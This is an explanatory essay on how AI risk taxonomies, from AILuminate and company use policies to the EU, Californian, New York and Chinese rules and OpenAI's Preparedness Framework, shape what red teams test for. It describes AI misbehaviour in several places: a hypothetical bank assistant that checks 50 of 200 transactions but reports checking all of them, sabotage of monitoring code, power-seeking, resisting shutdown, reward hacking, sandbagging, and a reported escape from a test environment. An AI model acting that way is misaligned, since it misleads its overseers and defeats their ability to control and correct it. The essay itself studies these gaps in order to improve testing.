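# How AI risk taxonomies decide what red teams test for and what they miss

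## What is an AI risk taxonomy, and what does a red team do with one?

An AI risk taxonomy is a list of the ways an AI system can cause harm or fail, organised into categories. Governments, AI companies, standards bodies and security groups publish these taxonomies. Each category typically has a short name, such as "privacy" or "violent crimes", and a few lines defining which behaviour counts. A red team uses the list to plan its tests. It writes questions or scenarios for each category, puts them to the system, and reports the results by category.

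Much of this testing is called red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find weaknesses before others do. The practice began in military war games, where a red team played the enemy. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, trace it from there to cybersecurity, where red teams stage break-ins, and then to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. In their reading, this history led testers to picture harm as something a hostile person does with or to a system. Some failures involve no hostile person, and whether a tester finds those depends a good deal on whether the risk taxonomy includes them.

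### Terms that testers use

Engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk. Harm is the damage itself, such as a pensioner losing her savings to a scam. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a chatbot that writes convincing scam letters on request. Risk combines how likely an event is with how severe its consequences would be, so that chatbot poses a greater risk with ten million users than on one researcher's laptop. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) uses "AI incidents" for actual harms and "AI hazards" for potential dangers. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) follow the OECD's usage in *AILUMINATE*, a safety test for chatbots, and add that they did not develop their taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. Under these definitions, a "risk taxonomy" that doesn't include likelihood or severity is a list of hazards.

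A threat model is a stated assumption about who or what causes the harm, by what route and with what access. In one threat model, a fraudster with an ordinary account types requests into a chat window. In another, which requires quite different tests, the AI model itself causes the harm using its access to a company's servers, without anyone asking it to misbehave.

Red-team exercises can test for everyday failures. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in autumn 2024 with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for which 457 people enrolled. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors or nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers, which counted as failures because the organisers had listed them as such.

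A benchmark is a standardised test that uses the same tasks and scoring for every system, so that people can compare the results. For example, a tester might send the same thousand requests for help with fraud to ten chatbots and count the refusals. An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system meets a stated requirement. An auditor might check that a bank's chatbot supplier ran the fraud tests required by its contract and kept the records, without testing the chatbot themselves.

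### Who writes the lists

Governments write taxonomies to state which harms they expect agencies and companies to manage, whether by law or as voluntary guidance. Companies write them to state what users may not do with their models and which severe dangers should trigger extra precautions. Standards bodies write them so that many organisations can follow the same procedure and outsiders can check that they did. Security groups catalogue attackers' techniques and the weaknesses those techniques exploit, so that defenders know what to guard.

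A list that serves one of these purposes will leave out things that matter for another, and Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, argued that this is true of every classification. They describe a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to do some kind of work. Ideally the boxes follow consistent principles, never overlap and cover everything. Bowker and Star studied the classification of diseases, of race under apartheid and of nursing work, and found no working system that met those requirements. They say each category favours some point of view and silences another, which they consider dangerous but not bad in itself. British mortality figures for 1650 included 31 people killed by wolves. By 1948 the international list of causes of death gave only dogs and rats categories of their own, so deaths by wolf could no longer be recorded separately. Hospital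 records had no place for much of what nurses do, such as calming and teaching patients, so nobody reading them could tell that nurses had done this work. "We were just thrown in with the cost of the room", one nurse complained. Boxes such as "not elsewhere classified" catch some of what does not fit, but the number in such a box gives little idea of what is inside it.

### Failures that come from the system itself

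An alignment failure is harmful behaviour that comes from an AI system's own goals or habits, without a user or attacker asking for it. One kind is model deception, in which the system misleads its developers, users or testers. For example, a coding assistant might report that every test passed when it ran none. Categories called "fraud" or "disinformation" usually cover a separate problem, people using AI to deceive the public. Sabotage means that an AI system deliberately undermines its assigned work or the safeguards around it while appearing to cooperate. For example, a model assigned to write a program that monitors other AI systems might leave a flaw in it on purpose.

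Power-seeking means acquiring access, resources or influence beyond what the task needs, or resisting correction. For example, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) would be seeking power if it gave itself administrator rights to tidy a folder. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) tested for this by putting models in charge of a simulated Linux computer. After using human ratings to correct for bias, they estimated power-seeking rates from 0 to about 5 per cent, depending on the model. They regard power-seeking as a key driver of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Specification gaming (satisfying the letter of an instruction but missing its point) and resistance to having goals changed were more pronounced in their tests. But resisting a change of goals looks very much like resisting correction. Counting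 it as power-seeking would raise the rate without any change in the models' behaviour.

The word "own" in "own goals or habits" is also hard to apply, because it requires knowing why an agent acted. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), scoring programs inspect the state of the computer and record what the agent did, but not why. This makes the scores dependable, but calling an action an alignment failure requires further interpretation, since a mistake and a hidden aim can leave the same files behind.

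Reward hacking means scoring well by gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering jobs, gives the examples of altering the evaluation machinery and recovering hidden answers. The frequency of reward hacking varies widely. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, a sibling model trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers one model family on one set of tasks.

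The distinction between capability and propensity applies to all four kinds of failure. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a flawless scam letter but almost never write one unasked. In misuse, a criminal asks the model for help, so a tester mainly needs to know what the model can do and whether it will comply. Sabotage happens without anyone asking for it, so the tester has to find out what the model does when it has the chance.

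Many existing tests measure propensity poorly, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). Some confuse it with capability, so a model too weak to hide a flaw in a program will look loyal. Others ask the model what it would do in an imagined situation, with nothing at stake. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests for power-seeking in two ways. It first uses multiple-choice questions about situations without an obvious task, then gives the model a job to do as an agent, where it may pursue power as a means of finishing. The situation can matter as much as the model. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents seldom resorted to the behaviour under study, which includes resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, but the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the testers made it impossible to finish the task any other way. A propensity figure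 is therefore hard to use without a description of the situation.

### From a category to a grade

To turn a word on a list into a published result, someone has to name the category, define it, turn the definition into prompts or scenarios, set a scoring rule, run the test and report the results. Fraud is an ordinary category that can illustrate these steps. An undramatic case of model deception can illustrate a failure that has no category. A bank asks an AI assistant to check 200 transactions for signs of fraud, and the assistant looks at 50, then reports that it checked all 200 and found nothing.

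AILuminate, a test from the industry consortium MLCommons that Ghosh and colleagues describe, has 12 hazard categories. Fraud falls under "nonviolent crimes", with scams and money laundering. None of the 12 covers a system that misreports its own work, so an assistant that does this is first left out when the categories are named. The choice of categories can be quite personal. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or reuse datasets for red teaming. One had filled a dataset mostly with illegal suggestions because these seemed the most important, and gave less weight to fake news about celebrities. Another collected real users' attempts to trick a chatbot and sorted them into six types afterwards, which is closer to open-ended red teaming, or testing without a fixed list. Sorting afterwards can catch unexpected problems, but it leaves more to the sorter's judgement.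 Kennedy and colleagues report a related complaint that companies' in-house red teams favour the developers' own harm categories over ones that users might come up with.

AILuminate's policy defines a reply as unacceptable if it enables, encourages or endorses a nonviolent crime, and as acceptable if it merely describes one. This definition does not seem to cover the bank's assistant, even though any fraud it overlooked can now go ahead. The policy's examples are crimes that people commit, and such a broad reading of "enable" would also count a clerk's careless mistake as enabling a crime. Definitions also carry over from one test to the next. Ten of the 22 interviewees reused existing datasets along with their definitions of harm, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people rarely challenged a definition once it was in place.

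Someone then has to write the prompts that testers send to the system. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that taxonomies of attacks on AI agents rarely specify how to turn an abstract category into behaviour that a tester can observe. Prompt writers must therefore supply their own assumptions. AILuminate's writers imagined two users. One asks directly for hazardous help. The other knows a little about safety rules and offers a pretext, such as being a safety researcher. Both are malicious or vulnerable. This is a sensible threat model for fraud, but prompts written for these users will never include the request about the 200 transactions, because the bank employee who makes it is neither malicious nor vulnerable and wants something legitimate.

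Under AILuminate's scoring rule, human annotators judge replies by the written policy alone, whatever their personal views, and tend to treat truly ambiguous content as benign. They accept general knowledge about a crime but not a plan for committing it. If each annotator applied a private idea of harm, nobody could compare the scores. But an annotator who saw the assistant's false report would find a polite sentence about 200 transactions that breached no policy, and would mark it acceptable. Annotators may fail a reply under a different category from its prompt's, but only if the reply violates one of the 12 categories. Tests of agents also limit what counts as a failure. The audit in *OWE-Bench* counts an exploit attempt only when the agent's commands show its purpose, and false claims of success are recorded separately.

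The way a test is run adds further limits. AILuminate version 1.0 uses only single text exchanges, each with one prompt and one reply. To catch the bank's assistant, a tester would need the transaction files and a log of which ones it opened. Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 also worked with single exchanges. Most of the 22 were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the proportion inside companies may be different.

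Finally, testers report their results, often in terms of coverage, meaning the share of a taxonomy's categories that a set of tests examines, and how deeply. Kennedy and colleagues describe the aim more broadly, as a comprehensive view of everything harmful a system might do, but in practice people often measure coverage against the taxonomy. One interviewee considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category of a published taxonomy, but that judgment is only as reliable as the taxonomy. Exercises that test the taxonomy itself seem to be less common, though at a security conference in 2024 Kennedy and colleagues had red teamers provoke failures in six categories and also judge how useful the categories were.

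AILuminate grades systems from Poor to Excellent, both overall and for each hazard. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the results apply only to specific hazard categories and uses, and that no evaluation can guarantee safety. A bank that buys a chatbot with a high grade for nonviolent crimes learns something useful about how it responds to would-be fraudsters, but nothing about the 150 transactions that the assistant never opened. The report doesn't show that this kind of failure went untested.

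## What do governments tell testers to look for?

Governments have two main kinds of rules for AI risks. The first covers what a system produces, such as hate speech, or what people use it for, such as sorting job applications. The second covers the most capable models, whatever people use them for, because legislators fear that these models could cause disasters. Alignment failures appear in the second kind but rarely in rules on content. Neither kind usually covers a bank's assistant that checks 50 transactions but reports checking 200, because it produces no forbidden content and causes no disaster.

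### The EU's four levels of risk

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in phases. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, lists nine banned practices at the top level, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work, and harmful manipulation and deception. The second level, "high risk", covers uses such as marking exams, sorting CVs and scoring people's credit. For the third level, which includes chatbots, the main requirement is that people must be told they are dealing with AI. The fourth level is largely unregulated by the Act.

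The Act's ban on deception covers techniques that distort people's behaviour and do them significant harm, which doesn't describe the bank's assistant very well. The assistant doesn't seem to count as high-risk either, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. If it did count, the requirements for accuracy and human oversight might well lead a tester to the 150 unopened transactions, even if nobody called the problem deception. But the EU has postponed those requirements to December 2027 for some systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

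### The EU's rules for the most capable models

General-purpose models, which developers build into many different products, have separate rules. The strictest apply to models with systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but does not specify which dangers a company must test for.

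The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) fills in much of this detail (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree always to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as helping someone to make a weapon
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do
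- loss of control, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The Code describes the first three as things that a model might enable, which suggests misuse by a person, although accidents with dangerous materials count too. Loss of control can start with the model itself. The Code lists its possible origins, including misalignment with human intent, deception, resistance to goal modification, power-seeking and self-replication. Deception and power-seeking are therefore possible origins of a specified risk, not specified risks themselves. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four, starting from broad types such as risks to public health.

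An appendix lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities that could create systemic risk. The capabilities include evading human oversight, deceiving people, automating AI research and recognising an evaluation. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, "colluding" with other AI systems, harmful resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. Neither California's law nor China's standards are as detailed on alignment failures.

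The Code's glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. This includes a model detecting a test and deliberately underperforming, which testers call sandbagging. Because the behaviour must be systematic, a tester would have to show a pattern in the bank's case, since one false report about 200 transactions might be a lapse. Even then, the pattern would matter under the Code only if it contributed to a large-scale risk.

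The security appendix covers sabotage under "insider threats". Signatories must protect themselves against models that commit sabotage or copy themselves out of secure storage, much as they would against disgruntled employees. But the only measure listed against sabotage of a model's training and use is to check the training data for tampering. That check could miss a model that leaves a flaw in a monitoring program without touching the training data. A tester could still examine such behaviour as a possible route to loss of control. Reward hacking has no entry of its own in either list of risk sources, though it would fit under misalignment with human intent.

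How much a company must do about propensities is less clear than the list suggests. Signatories agree to test a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" (affordances include the tools and access it has). The "and/or" seems to let them test only some of these. For the four specified risks, signatories must set thresholds based on capabilities and may add propensities. It makes sense to begin with capabilities because a model that can't evade oversight poses little danger of doing so, but if it can, testers also need to know whether it would.

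Under other parts of the Code, testers must minimise the risk that a model deceives them during an evaluation, and they should have at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must test the model, unless the company has shown that the model is similar to one already found safe, or has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. Signatories must also include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, which is unusual in a regulatory document. However, the stated purpose of this testing is to improve understanding of systemic risks the company has already identified, so a strange result that seems unrelated to those risks could easily go uninvestigated.

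### What the EU can enforce now

The Code is voluntary, and a company may decline to sign it and show compliance with the Act in another way. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's objectives, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces. The duties in the Act bind every provider, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require companies to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, adds that it can demand that a company withdraw a model.

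A company that hasn't signed the Code would probably still struggle to justify ignoring loss of control. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists it among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. By November the Commission was asking about matters close to alignment failure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, how they had changed their practices in response, and about reports that new models are becoming harder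 to monitor. A regulator that relies on the answers will learn mainly about failures that the companies noticed. The signatories of an open letter summarised in the newsletter object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results itself.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. According to the law firm BCLP, the deadline for reporting is two days for an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

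The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. If a developer catches a model deceiving it before anything else happens, there may be no such consequence to report. The Code treats an event that could have become a serious incident as a "near miss". Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, but the commitment to report covers serious incidents.

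### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 explicitly addresses models that deceive their developers. It covers "frontier" models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) summarises the four main duties: publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publishing a report before releasing a new model, sending risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents to that office.

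Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a very large loss in a single incident. The loss must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- providing expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
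- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition of a critical safety incident covers four kinds of event. The first is death or injury from loss of control of a model. The second is death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

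The part about deception is the only one that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. A developer may therefore have to report a model that deceived its monitors even if the deception had no consequences, while a loss of control without deception becomes reportable only when someone dies or is injured. This seems a sensible way to get early warnings, since a model that deceives its monitors may also conceal other behaviour.

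SB 53's definition of a reportable incident excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without this exception, developers would have a reason to avoid such tests. But the state may never receive an incident report about deception that a red team provoked, however worrying. The exception would presumably not apply if a model deceived its developer during a test designed for another purpose, such as measuring hacking skill. Everyday deception, such as an assistant's false report about fraud checks, also falls outside the definition because it hardly increases the risk of 50 deaths.

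SB 53 also lets large developers choose how to assess catastrophic risk. They must publish their approach and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The approach must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but the developer decides how thoroughly to test for that risk.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* traces it from the governor's first signature in December 2025 to the final amendment in March 2026. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the earlier version defined a safety incident differently, as an event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, through causes such as autonomous behaviour, failed safeguards or the release of model weights. That account does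 not mention deception, though a model that deceived its monitors could have counted as a failure of safeguards.

The amendments brought the Act closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and both now use the terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". New York therefore appears to have adopted California's references to evading control and deceiving the developer. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. But the final version omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Those audits might have let outsiders check whether a company looked for evasion or deception at all.

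Reports must also state whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. This is especially useful for alignment failures, because developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, and a model may have chances to sabotage that work long before the model reaches customers.

### The US order on access before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks AI companies to give the federal government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary, but companies may have less choice in practice. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system.

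Cybersecurity is the only test area the US government has made clear. Its AI executive order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities, according to *美发布新版人工智能行政令* (王, 2026), an article on a Chinese military news site. The results help determine whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". An official later told reporters that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). In October, however, Conner noted that the administration had not published it and that it was unclear which models it covered.

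The order's stated concern is a capability, namely what a model can do to computer systems. A model with modest hacking skills could still mislead its developer, and a cyber benchmark would give little indication of that. Government testers might also examine deception or sabotage, perhaps without the public knowing.

### China's 31 content risks

China gives testers the most specific instructions, and almost all of them concern content. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which set out what the assessment should contain.

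An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | inciting subversion of state power, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | harm to health, reputation or privacy |
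| Failure to meet the needs of specialised services | 2 | inaccurate or unreliable answers |

The requirements turn this list into red-team questions. Providers must maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. Testers draw a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Providers also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from the first set and no more than 5 per cent of a sample from the second. The second set is useful because a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise look safe.

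For the bank's assistant, the closest match is the risk of inaccurate answers, which the document applies only to specialised services with higher security needs, such as medical information and critical infrastructure. Even if the bank qualified, 20 questions with written answers would not reveal how many transactions the assistant had opened. Elsewhere, the document urges caution about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, but none of these is among the 31 risks, so providers don't have to write any questions about them.

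A Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the 2024 document in November 2025 and kept the 31 risks. The "T" in its number means that it is formally voluntary, but a company that wants to register a chatbot has a strong reason to follow it because it describes the assessment that officials expect.

China deals with loss of control in a separate document. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) included the risk that AI could acquire resources on its own, replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0, from September 2025, gave the subject more prominence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. The framework is guidance, however, and has no counterpart to the 2,000 questions, which include a set number on age discrimination. A tester who wants to examine power-seeking therefore has to design the test from scratch.

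### Which duties are binding

The following table compares the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rules | Alignment failures named | What companies must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU risk levels | None directly | Avoid banned practices and meet requirements for high-risk uses | Bans largely in force; high-risk rules postponed |
| EU systemic-risk rules, with the Code | Loss of control, deception, sabotage, power-seeking | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks; the Code itself is voluntary | Enforceable since August 2026 |
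| California's SB 53 | Evading control, deceiving the developer | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Apparently the same as California | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |
| US executive order | None publicly known | Nothing formally | Framework final but unpublished |
| China's standard for generative AI | None among the 31 risks | Assess content before registering; the standard is formally voluntary | In effect since November 2025 |
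| China's governance framework | Loss of control, power-seeking | Nothing | Guidance |

The EU comes closest to a binding duty to test for alignment failures, because Article 55 requires evaluations and the Code lists what those evaluations might examine. California requires companies to disclose how they handle some of these failures and to report the most serious cases. China's detailed testing requirements don't cover alignment failures.

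This division has practical reasons. A regulator can judge a chatbot's insult or bomb recipe by reading it, whether a malicious user asked for it or the model produced it unprompted. Finding sabotage may take weeks of work and access to the model's tools and records, which is a lot to ask of every small company with a chatbot. Legislators have also been concerned with disasters, which seem more likely to come from the most capable models.

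But even a less capable model can overstate how much it checked. A supplier could build the bank's assistant on a small model that falls below the EU and Californian thresholds. Banking rules or the supplier's contract might still require accurate records, but none of the AI laws described here would clearly require anyone to test whether the assistant describes its own work accurately.

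## What do AI companies' own lists contain?

AI companies typically publish two lists of risks. An acceptable-use policy lists what users may not do with a model, such as harass people or write malware. A frontier safety framework lists the severe risks the company tracks in its most capable models, the tests for them and the results that trigger action. Neither list has an obvious place for the bank's assistant that misreported its fraud checks, because no user broke a rule and the consequences were far from catastrophic.

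### What users may not do

An acceptable-use policy is usually part of the terms of service, so a company that catches a customer running a romance scam can close the account. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, put similar rules in the licence but have much less power to enforce them, because people run these models on their own computers.

Either way, only a person or an organisation can break the rules, because a model doesn't agree to terms of service. A list of forbidden uses therefore doesn't naturally cover what a model does unasked. Red teams can still use the list to check whether a model helps people who ask for something forbidden.

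*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares these policies with each other and with government rules. It covers 16 documents from nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Cohere, Mistral, Stability AI, DeepSeek and Baidu) and eight government policies (two from the EU, one from the US and five from China). The company policies date from 2023 and 2024, and companies revise them often, so the findings describe only that period.

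The researchers read every line of each document, extracted the risks, and gave each risk the same name throughout. OpenAI, for example, prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice that no qualified professional had reviewed. Google's policy for Gemma, its family of open models, prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession. The researchers recorded legal, medical and financial advice as shared risks, and listed accounting separately because only Google named it. They did this by hand because a language model might have invented risks that weren't in the documents.

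They then grouped the specific risks into broader categories, ending up with 314 risks in 45 groups, 16 larger groups and four top-level categories.

| Top-level category | Groups | Specific risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational | 6 | 38 | malware, advice in regulated industries |
| Content safety | 17 | 79 | harassment, child sexual abuse |
| Societal | 14 | 52 | fraud, political manipulation, defamation |
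| Legal and rights-related | 8 | 145 | privacy violations, discrimination |

The total of 314 depends partly on how the researchers counted. For privacy, they combined each kind of violation with each kind of sensitive data, such as health or location, which produced 72 risks. For discrimination, they combined discriminatory activities with 20 characteristics, such as race and age, which produced another 60. Together, these two subjects make up 42 per cent of the list. A tester who wrote one prompt for each risk would write more prompts about privacy and discrimination than about content safety and societal risk combined.

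### What the policies had in common

The researchers grouped the 16 company documents into 13 sets. OpenAI, Meta, Google and DeepSeek have two sets each, so a finding that applies to 6 of the 13 sets may apply to fewer than six companies.

All 13 sets covered privacy violations, sensitive data, harassment and other criminal activities. All but Baidu's covered child sexual abuse. The researchers distinguished 11 forms of harassment, including bullying, threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), but no company's policy named more than six. Two red teams could therefore both report that they had tested for harassment even if one had tried only threats and the other only insults.

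Only 6 of the 13 sets explicitly covered the "autonomous unsafe operation of systems". This category is the closest to an alignment failure, but it mainly concerns people who put a model in charge of something without a human in the loop. For example, a customer who connected a chatbot to a chemical plant's valves might break such a rule. If the chatbot then disabled an alarm without being told to, the policy would still address the customer's decision to connect it. "Deception" is also a category, but it is listed among the societal risks, next to defamation and political uses, and comes from rules about what users do to other people.

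DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70 per cent of the 45 groups. The researchers warn that coverage doesn't measure how hard a company works on safety, and that a longer list isn't always better. DeepSeek's policies were the most comprehensive partly because it operates in China, where the authorities require companies to prohibit things like "subverting state power". The researchers describe such requirements as censorship.

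None of the policies covered harm to workers, such as intrusive surveillance or worse jobs, although President Biden's October 2023 executive order, since revoked, did. A company that sells software to employers has little reason to forbid them from using it to monitor their staff, though the paper doesn't test that explanation.

### How the policies compared with government rules

The researchers found that companies' policies together named more risks than governments' rules did. They counted 23 of the 45 groups in EU rules, including recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's purpose. The AI Act attached mandatory requirements to only seven. China's rules also covered 23 groups. The paper is inconsistent about the US executive order, giving 20 groups in a caption and 16 in the text. It also reports that the EU, the US and China shared seven groups but lists ten, so neither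 total is reliable.

The researchers conclude from this that governments may have room to add requirements without burdening some companies. That seems hasty, because a company can forbid a use by adding one line to a contract, while complying with a law requiring it to test for and prevent the same use could cost a great deal. Comparing lists also doesn't show whether anyone enforces them.

The list of ten shared groups includes the autonomous unsafe operation of systems. China's 2023 measures on generative AI also covered it, but the policies of DeepSeek and Baidu did not, even though they matched more than 90 per cent of the categories in those measures. The companies' disclaimers made users responsible for all risks of using the service, including whether its content was true, complete and accurate. If the bank had built its assistant on such a service, the disclaimer would make the bank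 responsible for the 150 unchecked transactions and give the developer no reason to test for the problem.

### Why the comparison left out frontier safety frameworks

By the time of the study, Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks for severe risks. The researchers excluded these frameworks because they wanted to study uses that companies legally prohibit, which they could compare most directly with binding prohibitions in government policies. They also excluded documents about general problems with AI models, such as hallucination (making things up), unless they specified risks from particular uses.

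Both exclusions make sense in a comparison of prohibitions, but they removed the documents most likely to mention a model that sabotages its work, and some of those most likely to mention a model that reports work it never did. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* still presents its taxonomy as comprehensive and as a basis for safety evaluations. Evaluations based on it, such as the related benchmark AIR-Bench, start from a list of what people might do with AI.

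### What OpenAI tracks and what it studies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides severe risks into "Tracked Categories" and "Research Categories". The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures all three for every deployment the framework covers and sets two thresholds for each category. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" when it creates an unprecedented kind of danger, and it then needs safeguards even during development.

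Deception, sabotage and power-seeking are mostly in the five Research Categories, which OpenAI studies and may respond to in more limited ways.

| Research Category | What it covers | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
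| Sandbagging | Performing differently in tests than in real use | Better testing methods, or a cautious estimate of the model's true ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Making this a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deception, colluding with oversight models, planting flaws in safeguards code | Safeguards that withstand the behaviour, if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
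| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone create such a threat | Stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government |

"Undermining safeguards" is very close to sabotage as defined earlier, and would cover a model that deliberately leaves a flaw in a program for monitoring other AI systems. But the planned response depends on the model's scores in other categories. If it scored below High in biology, hacking and self-improvement, the table would require no response to the flaw. OpenAI presumably reasons that such a model couldn't do severe harm, which the framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

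To become a Tracked Category, a risk must meet five criteria, which OpenAI says it based partly on Meta's framework. There must be a plausible route to harm, and the harm must be severe enough. The harm must also be new, meaning that people couldn't already cause it with older tools, and it must be immediate or irreversible. Finally, OpenAI must be able to measure the capability behind it.

The requirement for measurement is particularly hard for alignment failures to meet. A tester can count how many known security flaws a model exploits, but a model that skilfully underperforms on purpose (sandbagging) gets a low score that looks genuine. OpenAI explains that some Research Categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, and that others don't cause harm directly but could weaken the safeguards against something else. Halting a product because of a test that nobody trusts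 would be unwise, but the requirement means that a dangerous behaviour can stay out of the Tracked Categories because it is hard to detect, which is also one of the reasons to worry about it. OpenAI has committed to developing better tests for the Research Categories and reviewing them periodically.

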